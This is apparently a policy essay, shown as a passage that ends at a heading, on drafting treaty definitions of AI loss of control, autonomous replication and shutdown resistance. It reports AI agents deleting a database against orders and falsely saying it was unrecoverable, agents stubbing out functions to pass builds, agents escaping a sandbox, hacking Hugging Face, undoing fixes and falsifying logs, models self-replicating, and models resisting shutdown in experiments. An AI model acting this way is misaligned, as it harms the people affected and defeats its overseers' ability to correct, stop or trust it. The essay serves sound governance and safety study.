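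For about a day nobody controlled the Morris worm, including its author, but it doesn't belong in the treaty. It was not an AI system, and it could spread only by the few methods Morris had written into it, so it could not adapt when administrators closed them off. Morris was convicted under an ordinary computer-crime law. The case is useful because a clause that mentioned only self-copying would cover the worm, along with many viruses written since.

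Case 2 is a trading failure that involved no copying. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new trading software. Its staff had failed to install the software on one of eight servers, and old code on that server began sending a stream of unintended orders. In about 45 minutes the firm traded some 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. The staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Investors had to rescue the firm within days.

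A definition should exclude Knight because nothing prevented its staff from disconnecting the system, and because the loss, though enormous for one company, fell far short of a national emergency. The staff were slow to act because they did not know what was wrong. The fact that a bug caused the loss should not be the reason for excluding the case. Stix and colleagues argue that a "pure malfunction", meaning one with no misaligned goal behind it, could set off a catastrophic loss of control just as misalignment could.

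The third case did involve an AI agent, and it disobeyed instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

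People who worry about losing control of AI have both disobedience and false reports in mind, so this case is harder to exclude by wording than the first two. But Lemkin could have closed the session at any time. Stix and colleagues would presumably call the case a deviation, and a treaty that required two foreign ministries to consult over such an incident would not last long.

### Case 4: one engineer and 64 agents

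Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate more than 535,000 lines of it from one programming language to another. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026), he ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of an Anthropic model working at once. At their peak they wrote around 1,300 lines a minute. No one could read that fast, so he had other copies of the model review each change while he checked the output for problems.

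Within minutes of the first full run, the agents were overwriting one another's work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, some agents removed the errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so he added a rule that reviewers must reject such workarounds. Once the tests passed on every platform, he merged the result himself. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking successful.

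This is delegated autonomy, and the treaty should not restrict it. The agents took thousands of actions that nobody approved individually, and some were not what Sumner wanted, but he could halt the agents, correct them or discard the translation. A definition that required human approval of each action would outlaw this kind of work. A loosely worded clause on self-improvement might also cover it, because Anthropic's coding agent runs on Bun.

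### Case 5: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The agents ran with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out, compromised parts of the company's own research network and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

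The best independent account of the scale is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and they had to use AI tools that they describe as often unreliable for much of the reading.

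How long it took to stop the agents depends on the starting date. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team closed the holes it knew of and rebuilt the service. By 8 July, the agents were communicating and back on the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on 19 July, when an alert about its own network led it to investigate, and it linked the activity to the Hugging Face breach a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

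Hugging Face, meanwhile, had detected the intrusion and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still could not say which model had attacked it. So for about a week, nobody who knew about the attack could switch the agents off. This is the best argument for a duty to notify, at least when the people who can switch the agents off are in a different country from those who know about the attack.

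Whether this was a loss of control is disputed. The argument against is that OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point. As far as the published accounts show, the models never left the company's own computers, and it only had to end the runs. OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but by then it had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible, but does not say that this was one.

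There is also good evidence that OpenAI lost control. OpenAI had tried to fix the problem in early July, but the agents undid the fix within days. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. If control includes knowing what a system is doing, OpenAI arguably lost it in May and regained it in July.

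The agents' motives don't help much in classifying this case, because Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers whatever those motives were. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's postmortem as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and METR concluded that most of the effort went into finding out how the test was scored.

On balance, the case falls short of catastrophic loss of control, because the people in charge could end it as soon as they tried to stop the runs. It should still trigger a duty to notify as a near miss, because the agents defeated their containment and then a repair, and a more capable group of agents might have used those eight days to make sure OpenAI could not shut it down.

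### Case 6: Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. One model took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems in the hour or so before the repository's security removed it. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

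In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that its first search had missed. That brought the total to seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody was watching the runs, so nobody stopped them, but Anthropic or its testing partner could have ended any of them at once. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated, concealed what they did or pursued anything beyond the exercise. OpenAI's agents broke out of their enclosure, whereas Anthropic's used access that people had left open, though news reports such as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* mention the two companies' incidents together. Case 6 is a serious security failure and not a loss of control, and ordinary rules on reporting cyberattacks can deal with it.

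Anthropic's view of the case has changed, which matters for a definition's wording. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. In one experiment, researchers replayed the run in which the model published the malicious package, editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

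If the treaty definition had depended on what the model believed or intended, the answer in July might have been wrong by September, but the answer to whether somebody could have stopped the runs was yes in both months.

### Cases 7 and 8: systems in a state's hands

In case 7, a hostile state steals the weights of a frontier model, runs them in its own data centre and uses the model to plan attacks on other countries' infrastructure. The developer can do nothing about it, but the officials who run the model can direct it, correct it and switch it off whenever they choose.

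Negotiators should leave this case out of the definition, though some will want to include it because the harm could be catastrophic. If "loss of control" can mean control by the wrong people, governments will use the definition to accuse their rivals. Theft, proliferation and attack need separate rules. This case would count as loss of control only if the thieves couldn't stop the model either.

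That is roughly what happens in case 8. A minister signs an order to release an AI agent that spreads by itself through an enemy's military networks and chooses its own targets. The agent has a recall command. Three weeks later, copies turn up in hospitals and ports in neutral countries, where they keep choosing targets and the recall command has no effect. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, is a precedent without AI. It struck Ukraine first and then spread to companies around the world.

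Case 8 should count as loss of control from the moment the recall fails and the government has no other way to stop the agent. The minister chose to let the agent pick its targets, but she never meant to give up the ability to call it off. The government would object that it knowingly granted the agent its freedom, and that this was delegated autonomy like Sumner's. The cases differ because Sumner could still stop his agents.

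A more practical objection is that the countries most likely to build such an agent may refuse to sign a treaty that covers it, because reporting a failed recall would mean admitting to the operation. They may be right that the law of armed conflict already applies to some of the damage, but that law does not give neutral countries early warning. Other critics would say that the classification comes too late, and that a treaty should prohibit releasing any self-spreading agent whose recall might fail. That rule is reasonable, and a treaty could include both, because the prohibition covers the decision to launch and the classification covers what to do after a launch goes wrong.

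### Case 9: copies that nobody can find

A hosting company discovers that an AI agent has rented servers under a false name and is running copies of a frontier model on them. The company closes the account. Over the next two months, other hosts find and delete more copies. Payments and network traffic show that some copies are still running, but investigators can no longer locate them. So far the copies have harmed no one.

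This case should count as a loss of control, even though it has caused no catastrophe and may never cause one. Nobody can stop the system, and it could do great damage if its behaviour changes. Waiting until someone is injured would use up the only time governments have to prepare. The system resembles the Morris worm only superficially, because the worm could not rent a new server when it lost an old one.

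There are two serious objections. The first is that a treaty about catastrophe should not apply to software that is doing no harm, particularly when Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade. That grade is a good reason to doubt that the case will happen soon, but a poor reason to leave it out, since including it does little harm if it never happens. The second objection, which matters more, is about capability. A weak model that copied itself around the internet would be a nuisance that hosting companies would have time to deal with.

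The harder objection is that to prove nobody controls the copies, investigators have to rule out a person secretly directing them. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker even after analysing the attack in detail. If a criminal turned out to be giving the orders, case 9 would become a version of case 7, and a government that had notified everyone of a loss of control would have been wrong. That mistake is tolerable if the consequence is a telephone call, but a treaty could not safely allow another state to send troops to a data centre on the same evidence.

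### Case 10: the grid that nobody dares switch off

Suppose the grid operator from the earlier example has handed over to AI the moment-to-moment running of the network as well as the scheduling. The engineers no longer understand the AI controllers' decisions well enough to correct them, and nobody is left who could run the network by hand. Switching the controllers off would black out the country for weeks, and people would die. Training new staff and installing simpler equipment would take about three years.

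The answer is less certain for this case than for the other nine. The argument for leaving it out is strong, because modern countries already depend on many things they couldn't safely switch off, including the grid itself, and nobody calls that a loss of control. If dependence were enough, the definition might also cover payment systems and air traffic control.

Case 10 differs from ordinary infrastructure because no engineers understand the controllers well enough to change how they behave while they keep running. The operator's only means of control is to shut them off, which would cause the catastrophe that the treaty exists to prevent. If the controllers began to make dangerous decisions, the operator would have to choose between that catastrophe and the disaster that could follow from leaving them on.

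So case 10 should count, but a treaty cannot treat it like case 9. A duty to notify within 24 hours makes no sense when nothing happened on any particular day, and a prohibition would put the state in breach with no way to comply for three years. A duty to assess dependence, and to keep enough trained people and manual equipment to take the work back, could have prevented the situation much earlier. Governments that regard their power grids as their own business will dislike even that and may prefer to leave passive loss of control to their electricity regulators.

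## Wording a clause on autonomous replication

The best-known wording on replication is the first red line of IDAIS's 2024 Beijing statement, under which no system ought to "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Improvement needs its own clause. A negotiator could put the copying half into a treaty almost unchanged, but nearly every word in it has more than one reading, and some readings would prohibit things that cloud companies do routinely.

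### What counts as a copy

A deployed AI agent consists of the model's weights, the software that runs them and connects them to tools, and the instructions and memory for its current task. Engineers call the whole running system an instance. In a clause about an agent replicating itself, "itself" could mean any of these parts or all of them together.

If "itself" means the weights, the clause covers an agent that backs up its own model file every night while managing a company's storage, even though the backup does nothing until somebody runs it. If "itself" means a running instance, the clause covers cloud services that start extra instances of a model when demand rises and shut them down when it falls. This reading also covers a coding agent that splits a job among sub-agents, although these usually share one set of weights on the provider's machines.

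"Itself" could also mean the agent's software and memory without the weights. An agent built on a closed model could copy its instructions to a new server and keep using the model through the developer's paid service. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) mostly left such systems out of their Fudan University experiments, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, because the copy would stop working as soon as the developer switched off the service. A treaty could leave them out for the same reason.

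The Beijing line also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Otherwise, an agent could avoid crossing the line by installing a rival's model instead of its own. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites research in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion. But the wording might also cover an agent that downloads an openly released model because an engineer asked it to. It isn't clear whether installing a model counts as "creating" a system, or who decides whether the two are similar in ability.

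Researchers who test for replication use narrower definitions. Pan and colleagues require a running copy that has the same functions as the original and does not depend on it to survive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts replication only when an agent deploys its weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software) on other machines without human supervision. A treaty could combine the two by defining a copy as a running system, with its own weights, that keeps working after the original stops. That would exclude idle backups, agents that depend on the developer's service, and most sub-agents, but not automatic scaling, because an extra instance can outlast the one that started it.

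### Ability or act

The words "be able to" prohibit an ability. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* supports this reading by describing the statement as a call to prohibit developing systems that can replicate autonomously. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead lists a red line against "engaging in unauthorized self-replication", which a system crosses only if it actually replicates without authorization.

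The example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines bans an ability, since it covers systems that can replicate without explicit human authorisation. Some summaries have changed this. Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, for instance, says no AI should "be allowed to" self-replicate, which could mean that systems able to do so are acceptable as long as nobody gives them permission. The change is harmless in a blog, but in treaty negotiations it could lead delegations to believe they had agreed on a rule that they understood differently.

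Ability also depends on where a system is running. A model on a locked server cannot copy its weights if it cannot read them, but it might be able to with an administrator's password. A ban on ability therefore needs to specify the access, tools and time that testers should give the system. Otherwise, a developer could pass the test by restricting the system's access and restoring it afterwards.

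### Approval and assistance

"Explicit human approval" does not specify whose approval is required. A criminal who orders an agent to spread has explicitly approved the copying. The Global Call's "authorisation" is slightly better because it suggests a person entitled to give it, but a treaty would still have to identify that person.

The phrase also leaves open whether approval can be given in advance. An operator who sets a limit of 20 instances has explicitly approved up to 20, but has not approved each one individually as it starts. Standing permission like this is a problem for most rules on agents. Rejecting it would make automatic scaling illegal, but accepting it without a limit would mean that one sentence in a developer's terms of service could authorise any amount of replication.

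An experiment at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory shows how hard it can be to tell whether an operator approved a copy. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 21 models in charge of an online service and told them to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as traffic rose, without mentioning replication. The natural solution, which a human engineer would also have used, was to order more instances of the agent's own service from the software that manages the machines.

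Two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, started new instances in all ten trials. Qwen started 66 in total, more than the task needed every time, while Claude started 20 and never exceeded what the task needed. The researchers say more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure. That seems too strong for this part of the experiment, because the instances stayed in a cluster whose owner could shut them down. But the Beijing wording, read literally, would treat both models as having breached it.

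In a variation more useful to a drafter, the researchers asked the agents to fix the service but explicitly forbade them to consume cluster resources. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been careful before, still started new instances in all ten trials, while an older Claude model started none. Nobody could argue here that the operator had approved the copies, although the instructions did conflict.

The words "and assistance" add a requirement that a person help. The best reason to include them is that an agent might obtain approval by deceiving someone, and a step only a person could carry out would be a second barrier. But companies automate deployment so that nobody has to help, and an engineer who approves a new instance and lets software start it has given no assistance.

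The grammar is also ambiguous. "Without approval and assistance" could describe a copy that lacks either one, or only a copy that lacks both. On the second reading, the clause would allow copying if a person helped without approving it, perhaps by leaving a password in a file. A treaty drafter should drop "assistance", as the Global Call did.

### The steps a clause could attach to

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, breaks replication into four abilities. The agent must obtain its weights, obtain money or computing power, deploy a working copy, and keep that copy running without falling back under human control. Each step involves different people, so the step a clause covers would determine whom it binds.

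| Step | Example of a test task | Who could owe a duty | Main weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy weights off a protected server | The developer | Does nothing about weights already public |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check | Hosting and payment companies | Honest customers and ordinary fraudsters do the same |
| Deploying a copy | Set up copies across a network that can repeat the task | The operator; the owner of the receiving computer | Resembles normal scaling |
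| Persisting | Build a system for commanding many machines | Hosts and governments | Comes late |

A security duty fits best at the step of obtaining the weights, because a closed model has only a few copies and its developer knows where they are. A state could require the developer to guard those copies and to report any unexplained transfer, even one that has not caused the death or injury that triggers reporting under SB 53.

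Replication itself is better defined at deployment, because until then there are only files and accounts, not a second system to find and stop. Persistence is closest to loss of control, since it begins when people try to remove a copy and fail. Waiting for persistence would reduce warning time somewhat, but it is a good trigger for notifying other states, which do not need to hear about every copy that an administrator quickly deletes.

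### What the experiments have shown

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that two openly released models could already replicate. The researchers told each system to "replicate yourself" on a machine that already held its weights. Alibaba's model succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's in five. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model because of a suspected conflict between programs. The experiment was an early warning but is now mostly of historical interest, because the systems did not have to copy anything to another machine.

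The Fudan team's larger study, in March 2025, covered 32 systems with ten trials each, and the copy now had to run in a separate software environment on the same physical server. The researchers again ordered the copying and supplied credentials for the target environment, but they gave no procedure and deliberately omitted some required software from the installation list. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of its trials. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system working on another task encountered information about a planned shutdown and copied itself without an explicit instruction.

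These results appeared to contradict OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested more capable models and reported minimal risk. The Fudan researchers argue that the companies had not brought out their models' full abilities and had published too little about their agent software for anyone to check. They may be right, but some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. The Fudan task was easier in one respect, because the systems received working credentials, whereas OpenAI's tests of acquiring resources included a Bitcoin wallet. But the Fudan systems also had to copy themselves, which is harder than installing a small model made by another company, as OpenAI and DeepMind asked their models to do.

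By contrast, RepliBench, which AISI published the same year, concluded that no model it tested could yet perform all the parts of replication. AISI tested seven frontier models on 20 families of tasks. In 15 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but this fell to nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. No model got past a simple identity check using a forged document and a matching photograph. The scores may understate the models' ability, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

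Uuk and colleagues judged that both studies measured replication reasonably well, but graded the Fudan evidence "weakly plausible" and RepliBench "weakly implausible". Under their rules the two grades cancel out. They add that neither study showed a system replicating over a long period through realistic obstacles, such as paying for computers and avoiding detection. The two teams' findings are compatible, because Fudan showed that a system can copy itself to a machine it has been given access to, while AISI showed that it would struggle to gain access to one and stay there. If a treaty used the word "replicate" without specifying which of these it meant, governments would have the same dispute as the two teams.

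RepliBench scores rose quickly. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 states that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at deploying copies and keeping access. AISI warned that these are simplified tasks in controlled environments, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row undetected.

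The same report defines self-replication as models creating copies of themselves without being explicitly prompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as finding "not yet evidence" that models attempt this spontaneously. Most of the Fudan trials would not count under that definition, because a person ordered the replication. A treaty should not adopt the definition, since an agent that spreads on a criminal's orders may be just as hard to remove as one that spreads without orders.

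*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports the strongest result so far. In this work from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, AI models both broke into a machine and installed a working copy of a model on it. The most successful openly released model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task. The closed models could not reach their own weights, so they installed an open model instead. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did this in 29 of 36 runs, compared with two of 36 for Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

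In one demonstration, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human involvement, copies of the model then set up further copies in the United States, Finland and India, before the researchers stopped the demonstration.

Air and colleagues had told the models what to do, and the target machines had deliberately planted weaknesses and no defences. The models did not have to earn money or hide from anyone. *Signals in the Noise*, which appeared a month later, still held that agents could not replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques, relying on AISI's work from 2025. That is compatible with Air and colleagues' results if "fully" includes finding resources and surviving a search. But a model that anyone can download can now copy itself to a poorly protected machine. The newest closed model Palisade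 tested dates from March 2026, so the results probably understate what the latest models can do.

### Three drafts

The first of the three drafts below prohibits an ability, the second prohibits an act, and the third imposes a duty on states. Each is tested below against the Morris worm (case 1), Sumner's coding agents (case 4) and the untraceable copies on rented servers (case 9).

| Draft | Case 1: should be excluded | Case 4: should be excluded | Case 9: should be included |
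|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ban | Excluded, if "AI system" has a narrow definition | Probably included, wrongly | Included, if no person helped |
| Conduct ban | Excluded, on the same condition | Excluded, if advance approval counts | Included |
| Duty to prevent | Excluded, on the same condition | Excluded | Included, with a possible gap for open weights |

For case 1, all three drafts rely on the words "AI system" to exclude the worm. That works for a program from 1988 but is less reliable for newer ones. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes server software that pays for its own hosting and launches copies of itself. Each copy inherits a slightly altered "caution" setting that determines how readily it reproduces, within fixed limits. The software reproduces through a programmed loop with some random variation. It is far simpler than a frontier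 model, but a definition of AI as broad as the one in S. 2938 might cover it. The treaty should limit "AI system" here to trained models above a stated level of general ability, and leave simpler self-copying programs to computer-crime law.

The first draft follows the Beijing statement closely:

> No Party shall permit the development or deployment of an AI system that can establish, without human assistance, a working copy of itself or of a system of similar or greater ability.

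The best argument for this draft is that it applies before an agent has escaped. A developer can test a model before release, and a government can refuse permission based on the result. A prohibition is of little use once an agent has spread across several countries, so a ban on the ability to replicate autonomously may be the only kind that prevents an escape.

The draft fails because the skills a model needs to replicate are largely the ones that make it useful. In the Fudan study, models with higher general scores replicated more successfully, and success correlated most strongly with language and coding scores (about 0.7 for each). A model that can install software, fix errors and operate a remote server has most of what it needs to replicate. The draft would therefore prohibit good coding agents, including some that people have already downloaded and no government can recall.

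Even if a developer has trained its model to refuse, the model may still be able to replicate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of Palisade's runs but succeeded in a third of the others. Companies have also moved away from this kind of limit. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. A state that signed the first draft would impose a stricter rule than its leading companies accept.

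In case 4, the result depends on what the Anthropic model could have done, not on what it did for Sumner. Opus 4.6, which came out three months before his project, had one of the highest success rates in the Palisade tests. The open model it installed was weaker, so a lawyer could argue that it had not copied a system of "similar or greater ability". But a tester who gave it access to its own weights would probably find that it could copy itself. The draft would then outlaw a tool for an ability nobody had asked it to use. In case 9, the copies are good evidence of a prohibited ability, unless a person had been helping them.

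The second draft leaves the ability alone:

> Each Party shall prohibit the operation of an AI system that establishes a working copy of itself, or of another AI system of similar or greater ability, unless persons with authority over the system and over the receiving computer have approved in advance either that copy or copying within a stated limit.

This draft allows automatic scaling and sub-agents within limits someone has set, and lets researchers continue testing. It also applies to an event that leaves records, such as a new process, a file transfer or a payment. A criminal's approval would not count, because he has no authority over the computers he breaks into. This is probably the best of the three drafts for an ordinary domestic law.

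The draft clause regulates operators, which is a weakness in a treaty because the cases that matter most may have no operator. The developer may be able to show that it approved no copies and took every precaution, and the agent cannot be fined. The state meets its obligation once it has passed the law. Because a government could set a "stated limit" of a million copies, the draft would also need either a ceiling or a rule that the operator must be able to stop every copy it has approved.

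The draft correctly excludes case 4, since Sumner and his employer had evidently accepted that dozens of instances would run at once. It includes case 9 even if a criminal was secretly directing the copies, because the hosting company had never knowingly approved them. A test of approval is easier to apply than a test of whether anyone is in control, but a breach of this draft therefore does not prove a loss of control.

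The third draft puts the duty on states and makes location the main test:

> Each Party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent AI systems from establishing unauthorised working copies outside approved infrastructure. It shall notify the other Parties within 24 hours of learning of such a copy that it cannot locate or stop.

Approved infrastructure would mean computers that an identified operator has registered and can shut down. Anyone with access to the register could check whether a copy was running on one of these computers, without knowing what the agent intended or who had prompted it. Backups, scaling and sub-agents would normally stay on approved infrastructure. The duty would also apply to hosting companies, which can verify customers and close accounts. The clause's second sentence requires notification only when a copy persists, so a copy that a host finds and deletes within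 an hour would not have to be reported. The seriousness of an incident would depend partly on how fast copies multiply compared with how fast hosts remove them.

Case 4 is easy to decide under this draft, because Sumner's agents presumably ran where Anthropic had chosen to run them. In case 9, the duty to notify would begin once investigators knew that copies were still running but could no longer find them, which is roughly when other governments would want to be told.

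States would argue about what "reasonable measures" required. A government could also approve every data centre in its territory and declare the problem solved, so registration would have to depend on a demonstrated ability to stop the system. Otherwise, the draft would fail the test on relabelling. Smaller states would also need help inspecting hosts, which are often foreign companies.

Openly released weights pose a worse problem, because millions of people can lawfully run such models on unregistered computers at home. If the draft treated those copies as unauthorised, it would effectively ban open models, and several governments would refuse to sign. If it exempted open models, it would leave out the ones that Palisade showed copying themselves in full. In some of those runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public library instead of copying them from the first machine,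 although nobody had suggested it. No security duty on the developer could have prevented those downloads.

A narrower rule for open models could depend on whether the person responsible for a computer knowingly agreed to run the system. Someone who downloads a model for her own use has agreed, but the owner of a hacked server has not. The rule would have to disregard consent obtained by deception, as when an agent uses a false name to rent a server from a hosting company. Otherwise it would exclude case 9 whenever the model was open.

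## Wording a clause on resistance to shutdown

A copy of an AI system is hard to stop if nobody knows which server it is on, but a system can also keep running on a computer that everyone can find. Suppose an engineer orders an agent to stop, and an hour later it is still working. The agent may have disabled the stop command, the command may never have worked, or the engineer's manager may have cancelled the order because the agent was making money. A neighbouring state would see the same thing in all three cases, but preventing the first is a job for those who train the agent, the second for those who build the off switch, and the third for the manager who decides whether to use it.

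Each of the existing wordings deals with only one of these situations. The Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests a termination principle against systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" once people have lost meaningful control. This is a design duty, which a developer breaches by building a system without a working off switch, whatever the reason and even if the system never misbehaves. But the campaign summarises its source, the Universal Guidelines for AI, as an obligation to shut a system down once people can no longer ensure meaningful control. That duty falls on the operator, so a company with a working off switch would breach it by refusing to use the switch.

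Limb F of S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, reads "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". This describes conduct by the system, so it does not cover an off switch that is merely broken. The bill also counts an attempt as an adverse incident, so it covers an agent that tries to disable its off switch and fails.

A clause limited to resistance would miss many failed shutdowns. Barrett and colleagues use a safety-engineering method that divides a control system into a controller, the actuators that carry out its commands, the process under control, and the sensors that report back. If the controller is an engineer, she may miss the problem or make the wrong decision, and her command may reach the machine too late or not at all. An AI system can cause any of these failures, but so can a faulty cable or a badly written manual.

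The Global Call's wording covers all of them, but a treaty that used it would have to define "control" narrowly, such as the ability to direct a system. If control also included the ability to stop the system, people who had lost control of it could not terminate it, and no developer could comply.

### "Immediately" and "terminated"

The clause should replace "immediately" with a time limit based on what the system can do while it is still running. An hour would be far too long for a trading system like Knight Capital's but harmless for an agent that drafts letters.

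The clause also needs to specify when to start measuring the time taken to stop a system. OpenAI ended its agents' test runs once it tried to, so the time would be short if measured from the shutdown order, but nearly two months if measured from when staff first saw the agents behaving in unauthorised ways. Starting with the order is easier to verify, but it favours an operator who delays giving one.

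"Terminated" has at least three meanings. Ending one process would have left 63 of Sumner's 64 agents running. Shutting down every copy of a popular model would cut off millions of customers because of a fault in one session. Closing all access to the developer's service would stop the agents that depend on it, but would not affect weights people have already downloaded.

The most useful existing definition of shutdown comes from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The governor vetoed the bill, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. It would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, including unmodified copies, as long as the developer controlled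 them.

Limiting the requirement to what the developer controls is fair, since nobody can switch off a stolen copy, but a developer could then comply in full while the untraceable copies in case 9 kept running. The bill also did not mention programs that a model has already started elsewhere. The malicious package that Anthropic's model published in case 6 could have kept running on other people's computers after the model had stopped.

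### "Subverts" and the problem of purpose

In ordinary English, to subvert a mechanism is to undermine it on purpose, so someone who trips over a power cable has not subverted anything. Courts infer purpose from what people say and do, and from what a reasonable person in their position would have known, but they have no settled way to infer it for software.

SB 1047 tried to avoid this problem by including, as one category of critical harm, conduct by a model that "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime" requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A court would not have to decide whether the model had intentions, but it would still have to decide what a person doing the same thing would have had in mind. That is difficult when the instructions are unclear, as they were in the best-known experiments on shutdown resistance.

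Palisade Research gave 13 models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to receive the next one. Partway through, each model saw a warning that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the claim that dangerous AI would be hard to switch off.

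An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's resistance to 67%. It was still 2% after the researchers told the model that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported similar behaviour in a robot controlled by a language model, where explicit instructions again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

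Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous because the user had told the models both to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from doing so, without saying which mattered more. They rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, told it that shutdown came first, and explained that the way to comply was to ask for the next problem. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. The result was the same when the researchers said that a newer model would replace the one they were shutting down. Gemini's recorded reasoning from earlier versions of the experiment often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle.

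Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive. They agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, but pointed out that a clear order of priority had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. They also accepted that such a demonstration does not explain why a model behaves as it does, or when it will do so again.

Another difference is that Palisade counted only successful evasion, whereas DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance. By DeepMind's stricter standard, Gemini complied in 7% of runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown and in 84% with a plain one. In many of the runs where it didn't comply, it tried to submit or save its answers first. A treaty that prohibited "resisting shutdown" without defining it would leave governments to choose between these two ways of counting.

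Thorstad argues that Palisade's results give little support to fears of catastrophe because the models had no chance to do significant harm, there was only one task, and most of the resistance that remained when instructions were clear came from one model. Uuk and colleagues are slightly less dismissive and grade the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". Thorstad is probably right about catastrophe, but a drafter only needs to ask whether an agent will reliably stop when a person with authority tells it to.

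### Later tests on 2026 models

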